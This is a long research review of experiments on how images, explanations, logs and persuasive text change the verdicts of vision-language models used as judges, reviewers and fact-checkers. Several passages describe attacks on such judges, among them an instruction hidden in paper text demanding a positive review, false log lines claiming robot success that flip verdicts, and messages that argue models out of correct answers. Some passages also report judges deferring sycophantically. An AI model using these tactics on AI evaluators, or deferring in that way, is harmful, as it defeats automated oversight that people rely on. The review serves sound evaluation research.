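The common-law devices assume that someone can estimate an exhibit's probative value before the decision-maker sees it. Under Rule 403, a judge compares that value with the harm the exhibit might do. A judge who treats a drawing as an illustrative aid decides that it should have no weight of its own, and a judge who admits a summary decides that it keeps what matters in the originals. Authentication requires a rougher estimate of whether jurors could reasonably find the exhibit genuine. To give a limiting instruction, the judge has to know which conclusions the exhibit supports, and jurors then have to draw only those.

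## Does attaching an image change an AI judge's verdict?

Attaching an image often changes an AI judge's verdict, but not always in the same way. In some experiments, pictures that match the text raise a model's ratings, much as related photographs make people more likely to judge a claim true. In others, pictures change many verdicts without favouring the interpretation they show. For at least one kind of decision, a blank rectangle has about as much effect as a photograph.

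Unlike a court, an experimenter can choose pictures that have no bearing on the question, but few tests of AI models take full advantage of this. None of the experiments below repeats the 2012 celebrity design, which used the opposite claims "alive" and "dead". In most of them, the model doesn't judge whether a claim is true, so the results are indirect evidence about truthiness.

### Pictures that push ratings up

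In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) tested whether pictures make VLMs more likely to pass on news. They collected 500 news items, mostly about US politics, that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had assessed, half of them true and half false. They showed each item, with and without its picture, to four VLMs from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and the open model LLaVA-1.6. The models rated on a five-point scale how likely a social media user was to repost the item, and the researchers converted the ratings into "yes" or "no".

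Pictures raised the rate of "yes" answers by a relative 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. A 14.5% relative increase would take a rate of 40% to about 46%. In a statistical model that pooled all the answers, the average rise was about seven percentage points. In a separate analysis, the rise was about 2.5 points larger for false news than for true. Pictures therefore made the models more likely to share news and slightly worse at holding back false stories. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model with no significant difference between the two kinds of news.

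This doesn't show that the models found the stories more believable. The prompts described a user in the third person, because the models often refused to play unpleasant characters themselves. In 24 of the 25 versions, the user had a personality trait, such as narcissism, or a demographic profile. The model was in effect predicting what that user would do. People engage more with posts that have pictures, so a model that had learned this could predict more sharing without finding the story any more believable.

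Plebe and colleagues also told the models to identify elements of the picture that supported the story's message, an instruction that could apply only when there was a picture. On the pseudo-evidence account, people look for such support without being asked, but here part of the effect may come from the instruction to look for it.

The pictures may also have deserved some weight, since they were published with the news items, and a real photograph of an event makes a report of it more likely to be true. But if the pictures had worked mainly as good evidence, they should have helped true stories more than false ones, and they helped the false ones more. Some of the false stories may have come with misleading pictures that looked like evidence. The experiment can't test this, because each picture appeared with only one story.

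*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to truthiness, using a task that doesn't involve news. The study asked five VLMs to rate about 2,100 English words on measures including how concrete a word is, from 1 to 5, and how easily it brings an image to mind, from 1 to 7. Both questions are about the word in general, so no particular picture should settle the answer. The study presented each word with no image, with a white image, with random visual noise, with a photograph chosen for another word, and with a matching photograph from each of two collections.

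Matching photographs tended to raise the ratings, while photographs chosen for other words didn't shift them in a consistent direction. Similarly, in the first 2015 experiments, related photographs made trivia claims more believable to people and unrelated ones made no difference. Qwen2.5-VL rated the concreteness of the word "nature" 3 when it saw a white image or noise, and 5 when it saw either matching photograph. People had rated it 2.92.

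The effect on a model's accuracy depended on the word. On words that bring few images to mind, Qwen2.5-VL's typical error rose from 1.64 points with no image to 2.34 with a matching photograph from one of the collections. On words that are easy to picture, the error fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.01. A general increase in ratings would produce this pattern, because it corrects ratings that are too low and worsens those that are already high enough.

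Some of the images' effect on the ratings may have been reasonable, because a photograph that plainly shows what a word names, such as a pumpkin, is evidence that the word names something visible. Abstract words often had no such photograph, only the search tool's closest match, and their ratings were the least accurate.

People made a similar but smaller mistake. Jiang and colleagues had fifty people rate 500 of the words, with either a white image or a photograph. The participants' ratings also rose with the photographs, but without the broad loss of accuracy seen in the models. Many of the models' shifts were significantly larger than people's, even for photographs that annotators had judged unrelated or misleading.

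Jiang and colleagues asked only about concreteness and imagery, so the rise in ratings could be truthiness, or the model could have treated the photograph as evidence about the word. An opposite-claim test, which would also ask about abstractness, would help to distinguish these explanations. Truthiness would raise a word's ratings for both concreteness and abstractness, while treating the photograph as evidence would raise one and lower the other.

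### Pictures that change labels without pulling them

In the idiom experiment by Omar and colleagues, by contrast, pictures changed about a fifth of the judges' labels but did not make the judges more likely to choose the reading shown.

The researchers used 200 sentences, each with a different idiom, and half used the idiom figuratively and half literally. The pictures were AI-generated. A judge could call a phrase fully figurative, weakly figurative (when the figurative meaning is still linked to the literal words), both figurative and literal, or fully literal. The thirteen judges produced 52,000 labels, with and without the pictures and under several versions of the prompt.

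If images had an effect like truthiness, a picture of someone kicking a real bucket should have moved labels towards "literal", and a picture of a deathbed should have moved them towards "figurative". The two pictures led to different labels in 1,776 of 10,400 comparisons (17.1%). In those cases, 37% of labels matched the picture, with similar rates for figurative sentences (38%) and literal ones (35%). Only one judge exceeded 50%, by two points.

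The verdicts were therefore unstable, and if they shifted in either direction, it was away from the meaning pictured. One possible reason is that a picture of a real bucket might make a figurative sentence seem more figurative by contrast, but nobody has tested this.

The judges showed the same pattern when the prompt didn't mention the picture, so the instruction to ignore it doesn't explain why the picture didn't sway them.

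However, the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to fact-checking. Labelling idioms requires fine distinctions, and even the human annotators agreed only moderately. When a judge is close to the line between two labels, almost any change to the input can change its answer. Most of the changes were also small. Among the seven judges that agreed most with people, 71% of the changes between the two pictures stayed on the same side of the line between figurative and literal, for example from "fully" to "weakly" figurative. A judge with only two labels would have changed its answer less often.

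Judges varied widely around this average. Alibaba's small Qwen2-VL-7B, from 2024, changed 42.2% of its labels when shown a matching picture, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed 10.0%. GPT-5.2 also changed 7.7% of its labels when the picture stayed but the instruction to ignore it was deleted, so adding a picture affected it only slightly more than editing the prompt. All thirteen judges changed more labels for the picture than for the edit, but in the strongest ones much of the instability may be ordinary sensitivity to any change in the input. These rates can't be compared with a human rate, because no annotator labelled the same sentence twice.

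Photographs of defendants are a more worrying kind of irrelevant picture. In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) had four small VLMs decide whether to grant bail in Indian criminal cases. They paired the facts of each case with unrelated mugshots of Illinois prisoners. The untrained models matched the real decisions in only 42% to 58% of cases. The models' results did not differ significantly between Black and white faces or between men and women.

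The experiment can't show whether adding a mugshot changes the decision, because Basu and colleagues report no results for the case facts alone. Results were similar across groups, but each case appeared with many faces, and the models could have granted bail with one face and denied it with another while the group averages stayed level. Counting how often the decision in each case changed with the face would test this using the same data.

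### What a blank image does

If the mere presence of an image can affect a model, a blank image should affect it too. The clearest evidence concerns a different decision, whether to answer a request or refuse it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 openly available VLMs on nearly 2,000 requests, with and without a plain white image. Some requests were harmful, and others were harmless but sounded risky. Five of the models were tested both with and without written reasoning, for 22 settings in all.

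They analysed the results with signal detection theory, with "refuse" in place of "true". The white image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. In the 14 settings where the image clearly changed the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates moved in the same direction. The main effect was therefore on response bias, though the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also fell in eight settings and rose in three.

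An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the white image, with a correlation of 0.97 between the shifts they caused across the 22 settings. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the image's effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could compare them, so the extra length usually doesn't explain the shift. When the researchers blocked the rest of the model from attending to the image, part or all of the shift disappeared in four of the five models they tested.

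This is strictly a presence effect, and a large one. The white image shifted c by an average of 0.42, ignoring direction, compared with 0.16 for related photographs in the 2015 experiments on people. Some models became stricter and others looser, so the average of all 22 shifts is almost exactly zero, and pooling the models would make a blank image appear to have no effect.

Each model's shift was also consistent, unlike the instability in the idiom experiment. On a second run, the shift was within 0.05 of its first value in 14 of 15 settings. Someone who uses a single model therefore faces a lasting bias in a known direction.

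Developers train models specifically on when to refuse requests, so an AI judge's readiness to accept an answer might not shift in the same way. If it did, attaching an image would help a contestant with some judges and hurt them with others, whatever the image showed.

Other experiments with blank images suggest that the task matters. When Plebe and colleagues paired their news items with an all-black image, the sharing rate did not differ significantly from the rate with text alone. The rise in sharing therefore depended on what the pictures showed, not on the presence of an image.

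A blank image is not always a neutral baseline. In the word-rating experiment, Mistral's Pixtral had a typical error of 2.68 points on words that are hard to picture when it saw no image, 2.67 when it saw a matching photograph, and only 1.25 when it saw a white image. Both comparisons are needed to describe the photograph's effect, because the error with the photograph was almost the same as with no image but more than double the error with the white image.

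Models also use the content of images when it is relevant. Cai and colleagues had judges mark answers to questions about pictures, then replaced the pictures with a blank image. The judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition. A judge can therefore learn something from what an image shows, even if the image's presence also disturbs its judgment.

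### Figures in scientific papers

In peer review, a paper's figures are part of the work under review, so they should affect its score, but they should raise the scores of good papers and lower those of bad ones.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, once as text and once with figures. On a ten-point scale, the figures raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2. The scores rose in every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected.

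From the text alone, the models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Both scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8.

The figures also seemed to make the reviews less careful. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a speed-up in the abstract that contradicted the results. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen caught 11% of the errors when it had only the text and 6% when it also had the figures. Pixtral's rate fell from 18% to 14%. Across all reviews of these papers, the odds of catching an error were about 1.5 times as high without figures. Some errors were claims about a figure that only the figure contradicted, and neither model reliably checked those against the image.

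Part of the rise in scores might be justified, because a fair reviewer could mark a paper down for referring to charts that aren't there and raise the score once they were restored. But half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received, so the models don't seem to have noticed very often that figures were missing.

Another explanation is length, because figures make the input longer. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *MMReview*, a benchmark of 240 papers from 17 fields, found that models gave higher scores to papers with more pages, whether they read them as page images or as plain text. Human reviewers' scores did not follow the same pattern. The trend is therefore better evidence of a bias towards long papers than of any effect of images.

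In the same benchmark, 15 models scored papers from the text alone and from the text with figures, reasoning step by step before giving a score. For 11 of them, the average distance from the human scores was greater with the figures, though usually only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4's average distance rose from 2.01 to 2.09 points. These averages don't show whether the scores went up or down, but they provide no evidence that the figures made the models more accurate.

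Adding images can also weaken the influence of other input. Gao and colleagues hid an instruction in the text of papers telling the model to write a positive review. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score for 78% of the papers when it read only the text and for 57% when it also saw the figures. Adding the figures hardly changed the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o (36% to 34%), and it raised the rate for the smallest comparable Qwen model that showed a clear difference (19% to 28%). Still, the large Qwen model's result shows that an image can affect a verdict by reducing the text's influence, without supporting any particular verdict.

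### The results side by side

| Study | Models tested | Images | What changed | Directional bias or instability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plebe and colleagues | Four, from 2024 | Pictures published with news items | Willingness to repost rose by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true | Directional, upwards |
| Jiang and colleagues | Five, from 2023 to 2025 | Photographs matched to single words | Ratings of concreteness and imagery tended to rise | Directional, upwards |
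| Omar and colleagues | Thirteen, from 2024 to 2026 | Generated pictures of the right or wrong reading | About 20% of labels changed | Instability |
| Zhang and colleagues (refusals) | Seventeen, from 2023 to 2026 | White images and everyday photographs | Readiness to refuse shifted in 17 of 22 settings | Directional within a model, but the direction varies between models |
| Alharbi | Two, from 2024 and 2025 | The papers' own figures | Scores rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points; models caught fewer errors | Directional, upwards, though figures are evidence |
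| Gao and colleagues | VLMs from 2024 and 2025 | Papers' pages as images | Scores rose with the number of pages | Unclear, because scores also rose with text length |
| Basu and colleagues | Four, from 2024 and 2025 | Mugshots of unrelated people | No significant differences between groups of faces | Untested, because there were no text-only results |

Pictures can push a model's verdicts in one direction in one task and change them with no consistent direction in another, so the results don't support a division between biased older models and merely unstable newer ones. Qwen2-VL-7B took part in two of the experiments. With news items, it had one of the largest rises, 21% for false stories. With idioms, it changed more labels than any other judge, but only 52% of the labels that differed between the two pictures followed the picture, which is close to chance.

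The difference may come from the question the judge is asked. Reposting, concreteness and paper quality are all rated from less to more, and a matching picture seems to raise the rating. The idiom labels also form a rough scale, but neither end means that the judge approves of the sentence or accepts it. "Is this claim true?" has an obvious positive answer, so it resembles the rating tasks more than the idiom task. A truthiness effect in AI judges is therefore plausible, but it remains a guess until someone runs the opposite-claim test on them.

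Such a test would need to be larger than most of these experiments. Suppose a decorative photograph affects a judge as much as photographs affected people in King-Nyberg's analysis, raising the share of claims the judge accepts from 50% to 54%. Suppose also that photographs change 15% of its verdicts, about as many as among the better judges in the idiom experiment. Then 9.5% of verdicts would change from "false" to "true" and 5.5% from "true" to "false". An experimenter would need about 730 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting that imbalance. With 200, the number of sentences in the idiom experiment, the chance would be only about 30%.

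Recording the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts could reduce the number of claims needed.

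## When image and text disagree, which does an AI judge believe?

When the two disagree, AI judges often believe the text. In many experiments they accept a wrong answer that the image contradicts because the answer is detailed, comes with an explanation or matches a log entry. Researchers call this text dominance. It is the main reason to doubt that images persuade AI judges too much, since a judge that hardly uses an image may seem unlikely to be swayed by one.

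But the tendency varies widely between models and sometimes reverses. It also concerns what an image shows, so the mere presence of an image could still have an effect.

### Preferring the fuller answer

A judge that relied on the image should do much worse without it, but most judges in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* did only slightly worse. They chose the better of two answers to a question about an image, and the researchers measured how often their choices matched those of human annotators. On one benchmark, GPT-4o matched the annotators 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image never raised agreement by more than about four percentage points.

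The judges tended to choose the answer with more explanation, context or detail. For example, one question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image didn't show the name, while the other invented a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the name could not be determined from the image.

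To measure this informativeness bias, the researchers had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The bias is the difference between the two rates, which was 59 percentage points for GPT-4o and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

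The more informative answer was also the better one in about two-thirds of the pairs, which helps explain why judges could often choose correctly without the image. When the researchers balanced the set so that the more informative answer was better in half the pairs, accuracy fell to around 55%. More informative answers are usually longer, but length explains only part of the bias. Among pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's gap was still about 45 points.

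The researchers' remedy, called BIRCH, makes the judge check both answers against the image before comparing them. The judge corrects each answer, for example by changing "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" if the picture doesn't show the exact model. It then merges the corrected answers into a single reference and compares the two original answers with that reference.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where the less informative answer was better, agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. The method roughly doubled the time per judgment for the model the researchers timed. In a simpler method, the judge answered the question itself and used that answer as the reference. This slightly lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy. The judge became too strict and rejected correct details missing from its own answer.

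### Scoring answers without the question or the image

Some judges give high marks even when they lack what they need to check an answer. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10, then score the same answers again with the image replaced by a black one, the question deleted, or both. When the score doesn't fall, they call it text dominance if only the image was replaced, image dominance if only the question was deleted, and response dominance if both changes were made. In another test, they replaced the image with an unrelated one.

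Their measure is the share of the available points that the judge takes away:

deduction = (original score − new score) ÷ (original score − 1)

If a judge scores an answer 9 with the proper image and 5 with a black one, the deduction is 50%. If the score rises with the black image, the deduction counts as zero.

| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
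| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 28% | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 59% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34% | 27% | 91% | 62% |
| o3 | 28% | 35% | 60% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 21% | 20% | 30% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 15% | 12% | 37% | 25% |
| Average of all judges | 29% | 32% | 55% | 52% |

When given an answer with no question and no image, GPT-5.1 deducted only a fifth of the available points, while Gemini 3 Pro deducted almost all of them. Reasoning before scoring generally helped, but size and specialised training did not guarantee reliability. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which its developers trained to judge, was less reliable overall than its smaller version.

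On average, judges deducted about as little for a missing question as for a missing image. Many of them therefore seem to favour the answer they are grading rather than text in general. The comparison is imperfect, because a judge can sometimes guess a missing question from the answer.

Requiring a score may also be unfair to a judge that would abstain if allowed. When Lee, Park and Im gave three judges that option, the judges abstained in 7% to 26% of cases, and their deductions for missing material in the remaining cases were no larger than before.

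### Explanations that lower the bar

An explanation can mislead a judge much as extra detail does. In tests by Cai and colleagues, plausible explanations made judges more inclined to accept answers, with no clear average change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 14 judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain justification. Their rejection rate for right answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

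These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. A developer looking only at accuracy could miss that the judge was accepting many more wrong answers. That matters most where wrong answers are common, as they may be when the judge is grading a weak model.

Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, worked no better on average than plain justifications. Judges could also be misled about things they could see. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly by themselves, but when given persuasive explanations they rejected only 77% of wrong answers, down from 84%.

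The effect was strongest in the eight open models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Luna also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so an explanation can sometimes help a judge.

### Logs that contradict the video

When an AI agent makes a video or controls a robot, its judge may see a log of the agent's actions as well as images of the result. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) tested judges on 109 AI-generated clips. The judges had to decide whether a requested event happened, such as a woman drinking from a mug she had picked up. The event did not happen in 59 of the clips.

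Three open Qwen judges accepted between 7% and 19% of the failed clips when given only the frames, and 78% to 90% when also given a log that recorded success. GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose only from 12% to 14%. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not change, although Xu tested them on just 34 and 10 failed clips.

Trusting a log can be reasonable if it records a real check of the video, and the log in this test included a claim that such a check had taken place. Xu therefore tried a log containing only the agent's plan and a note that the video generator had run successfully. Such a log would look the same whether or not the woman drank, so its likelihood ratio is 1. One of the Qwen judges still accepted 72% of 36 failed clips with this log, compared with 14% from the frames alone. A larger Qwen judge accepted 25% with the log and 8% from the frames alone.

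Clear images protected the judges from some false logs but not others. When real footage plainly showed the wrong action, a log claiming the right one made little difference. But when the footage plainly showed the right action, a log naming a different one cut acceptance from 80–89% to 21% or less.

The commercial judges in Xu's experiments resisted the logs, but newer ones don't always. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, asked three judges whether robots in short clips were moving towards their goal or away from it. To make sure each judge was responding to the motion, they used only clips it judged correctly with the frames both in order and reversed. They then added one line of log text reporting progress when the robot was moving away from its goal. For comparison, they used a neutral line about how the camera had recorded the frames.

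| Judge | Clips | Verdicts flipped by progress line | Verdicts flipped by neutral line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most easily misled of the three judges. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong cut its flipped verdicts from 32 to 1. With the same kind of warning, Gemini stopped benefiting from accurate logs. All three judges ran with little or no reasoning and with low-detail images, so the log might mislead them less in other settings.

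Zhao and Yang also tested false claims that the robot had completed its task. For each clip, they tried up to eight claims, picked the first that worked and repeated it to confirm the result. The false claims flipped 37 of Qwen's 73 verdicts, while unrelated log lines picked in the same way flipped 7. For Gemini, the false claims flipped 6 of 63 verdicts and the unrelated lines flipped 8. They did not try this attack on GPT-6.1 Sol.

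### Arguing a model out of what it saw

Persuasive text can also change a model's answer about an image it has read correctly. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 920 multiple-choice image questions that all 11 of their models had answered correctly, then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. For a picture of a bird in flight, for example, the message might say that the bird must be sitting because the image has no motion blur.

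After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. GPT-4o-mini kept 16.3% of its correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.4%, GPT-4o 69.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.6%. Later messages lowered accuracy further, but each usually had much less effect than the first.

GPT-4o kept at least 79% of its correct answers when the message argued for a wrong answer using logic, claimed expertise or an appeal to emotion, but only 26.4% when the message simply insisted on the wrong answer. Insistence alone seems unlikely to be better evidence than a detailed argument, so GPT-4o may have been deferring to the user, as chatbots often do.

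A judge is supposed to check a contestant's claims, so it might defer to the contestant less than a chatbot defers to its user. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning. The 48-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often an argument would mislead an AI judge, especially a newer one that reasons before it answers.

### When a picture of text beats the text

If models trusted text more than images, a passage should persuade them less as an image than as text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested this on 13 models in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. They found questions that a model answered the same way five times in a row, then gave it a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same words.

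The passage has the same evidential weight in both forms, but nine of the 13 models followed it more often when it was shown as an image, on each of two datasets. The difference was usually small. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text on one dataset and 1.6 times as often on the other. GPT-4o followed the image more often on one dataset and the text more often on the other, and the two LLaVA models followed the text more often on both.

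In a second test, each model saw one passage as text and another as an image, each supporting a different wrong answer. Many models tended to follow whichever came last, and on one dataset Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so strongly in both orders. Reversing the order switched the preference between text and image for eight of the 13 models on that dataset and six on the other.

Order may therefore explain some of the apparent text dominance. Cai and colleagues put the misleading explanation after the image, and Zhao and Yang put the misleading log line after the video frames. Many of the models tested by Lee, Yoon and Kim favoured the later position.

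These results show that the form of evidence can matter even when its content is identical. But the images contained only words, so the results don't show that a photograph would persuade a model more than a description of it. The way a model processes images may be part of the reason form matters. When the researchers resized and divided images for a Qwen model the way LLaVA does, the Qwen model switched from preferring images to preferring text about as strongly as LLaVA did, perhaps because the words had become harder to read.

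### How a model settles a conflict

A model may follow the text because it gives text extra weight, or because it gets a clearer answer from the text than from the image. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates these explanations in four small open models, using 2,765 questions that each had a passage supporting one answer and an image supporting another. A passage might describe a grey sky, for instance, while the photograph showed a blue one.

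They measured each model's preference between the two answers with no evidence, with the passage alone and with the image alone. The change from the first measurement to each of the others gives the strength of the text evidence and the image evidence, as that model reads them. They then predicted the model's preference when it saw both:

log-odds of the text's answer = starting log-odds + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

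Evidence for the image's answer counts as negative. Suppose a model starts with no preference, the passage alone moves it by 3 towards "grey", and the photograph alone moves it by 1 towards "blue". If the text weight is 0.8 and the image weight is 1.2, the result is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, a 77% preference for "grey". The model follows the text even though it gives image evidence more weight.

The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences, including for combinations of blurred images and scrambled text that the researchers had not used to set the weights. Assuming that the model follows whichever source it is more certain about did much worse.

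With clear images and intact text, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. That makes sense, because the passage states its answer, while the model has to work out the image's answer. Two of the four models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave image evidence more weight than text evidence, but Qwen3.5 still favoured the text on one of the three sets of questions. A model can therefore favour the text without giving image evidence less weight. It may still undercount an image, however, if it extracts less evidence than the image contains.

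Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied what happens inside models during a related conflict, between an image and what the model expects to see. In one picture, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, where a model might expect a parrot. Eleven open models followed the image in 64% to 82% of such cases. The models were generally more likely to follow the image when it was clear and when their expectation was weak. These two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so they predict individual answers poorly.

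The models' preference for the image's answer depended mostly on the object that contradicted the expectation. Turning the eagle grey, for instance, would weaken that preference, while greying an equally large area elsewhere had little effect. On heavily blurred pictures, restoring the object alone made models follow the image 10 to 35 percentage points more often. But sharpening an already clear object did not help, which suggests that the models could detect it well enough and the problem arose later.

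To find where each model held the image's evidence, Vankadaru and DuTell ran it on the original picture but replaced its internal activity, a few layers at a time, with activity from a run on a grey copy. If a replacement weakened the preference for the image's answer as much as the grey picture itself did, the replaced part must have held the evidence. In the early layers, this was the part that represents the image. Between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers, the evidence moved to the position where the model forms its answer.

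In most of the models, a small group of attention heads (components that move information between parts of the input) helped carry this evidence into the answer. Switching off the 20 most important heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Amplifying them in nine models made only 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the model's expectation follow the image instead. The models used the same route when the image matched their expectation, so they seem to have no separate mechanism for rejecting surprising images.

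This evidence about AI judges is incomplete because the image conflicted with the model's own expectation, not with an answer or a log. Some of the findings also did not hold for ordinary photographs. But the results are consistent with judges that answer a question correctly and then accept a wrong answer to it. The model can encode evidence from the image that still has too little influence on the verdict.

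### Neglecting the content but reacting to the image

A judge can give too little weight to what an image shows and still be moved by its presence. The opposite-claim test measures these two effects separately. Suppose a judge starts at 50% on "The town closed its footbridge in March" and 50% on the claim that the bridge stayed open. It then sees the photograph of a barrier, which has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of "closed". It should move to 75% on "closed" and 25% on "open", but it moves to 62% and 52%.

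Half the difference between the judge's two shifts in log-odds is 0.20, less than a fifth of the 1.10 that the photograph warrants. Half their sum is 0.28, which is how far the photograph moves the judge towards whichever claim it accompanies. The judge has given the barrier too little weight, but the photograph has still made the judge more willing to believe both claims.

Some experiments show parts of this pattern. A blank white image changed how readily most models refused requests. In the idiom experiment by Omar and colleagues, pictures changed about a fifth of the labels but did not make them more likely to match the meaning shown.

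In *MM-JudgeBias*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B deducted only 14% of the available points when the image it needed was blacked out. Yet when Lee, Park and Im added an unrelated image to tasks that needed no image, its scores moved by about 18% of the largest possible change, compared with an average of about 10% for all judges. These figures combine rises and falls, and some of the movement is probably ordinary variation between runs, so they suggest instability more than a push in the contestant's favour.

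Adding a visual cue can also make misleading text more persuasive. In an experiment with 12 judges, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that an answer named. The box marked the object's location correctly even when the answer was wrong. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with an explanation, and 50.3% with both an explanation and a box. Adding the box hardly changed how often they rejected right answers, so it seems to have made them worse at telling right from wrong.

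The studies also differ in whether any text contradicted the image. In most of those that found text dominance, the judge had an answer, explanation or log that did. In the news-sharing and word-rating experiments, where pictures raised ratings, no text contradicted the picture. Under Barua and colleagues' formula, a clear statement would outweigh weak image evidence, but that evidence could still change the decision when the text is largely inconclusive. Xu similarly argues that misleading text should matter most when the images leave the judge unsure.

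That formula can't by itself explain a truthiness effect. It predicts a choice between two specific answers, such as "grey" and "blue", and doesn't include a general willingness to say "true" that a photograph could increase. A decorative photograph that favours neither answer would not change the prediction. To cover truthiness, the formula would need an extra term for how strongly a photograph pushes the judge towards the claim it accompanies, and none of these studies measured that.

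The difference matters for remedies such as BIRCH, which makes a judge use more of what an image shows. Its developers did not test whether it also stops a decorative photograph from making a claim more believable.

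## Do images that look like proof deceive AI judges?

AI judges often mistake generated images for genuine ones. In two tests from 2026, VLMs failed to detect most of the generated documents and photographs, and many cited an official-looking layout or natural lighting as a reason for calling an image real. Neither test measured how far a convincing fake moves a judge's belief in a claim.

A fake photograph of a barrier on the footbridge looks like proof, unlike a decorative photograph, which can raise belief without seeming to prove anything. A judge fooled by the fake is mistaken about where the picture came from, since a judge with good reason to think it genuine would be right to change its belief.

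### How easily the image could exist if the claim were false

Without fabrication, the photograph of a barrier was three times as likely if the town had closed the footbridge (60%) as if it hadn't (20%), a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio falls as fabrication becomes more common.

Let f be the chance that someone making the false claim, with no real barrier to photograph, generates a picture of one. Then:

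P(seeing the image if the claim is false) = 0.20 + 0.80 × f

If people making true claims never fabricate, and the judge can't tell a fake from a real photograph, the picture's proper weight depends on f as follows.

| Chance of fabrication (f) | P(image if claim is false) | Likelihood ratio | A judge at 50% should go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 10% | 28% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 25% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
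| 50% | 60% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 75% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% |

A judge that ignores fabrication gives the claim a 75% probability in every row. It can describe the picture perfectly and still be wrong, because it underestimates how easily the picture could exist if the claim were false. In the last row, the picture counts against the claim because people making false claims supply such pictures more often than people making true ones.

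Cheap image generation can raise f. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trust recordings partly because faking them has been slow and expensive. The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes therefore reduce how much information videos give viewers.

Social norms can also affect f. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we consider the norms around recordings, and that the long history of photo manipulation offers precedents. Norms could keep f low even when faking is easy, for example because a news photographer who fabricated a picture would lose their job. But such norms restrain strangers less than accountable sources. Courts require whoever offers a photograph to authenticate it, while an AI judge may receive only the file.

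### How people respond to convincing fakes

Guo and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more when the pictures looked realistic or seemed to give evidence. In their preregistered experiment, 212 people in the United States saw 40 headlines with pictures. Twenty headlines were true and came with real photographs. The researchers wrote the other twenty, which were false, to match pictures that users of the image generator Midjourney had posted online.

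Participants first rated how realistic each picture looked, then read its headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. They later rated how much they believed each headline, from 0 to 10. For false headlines, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of rated realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of rated evidence.

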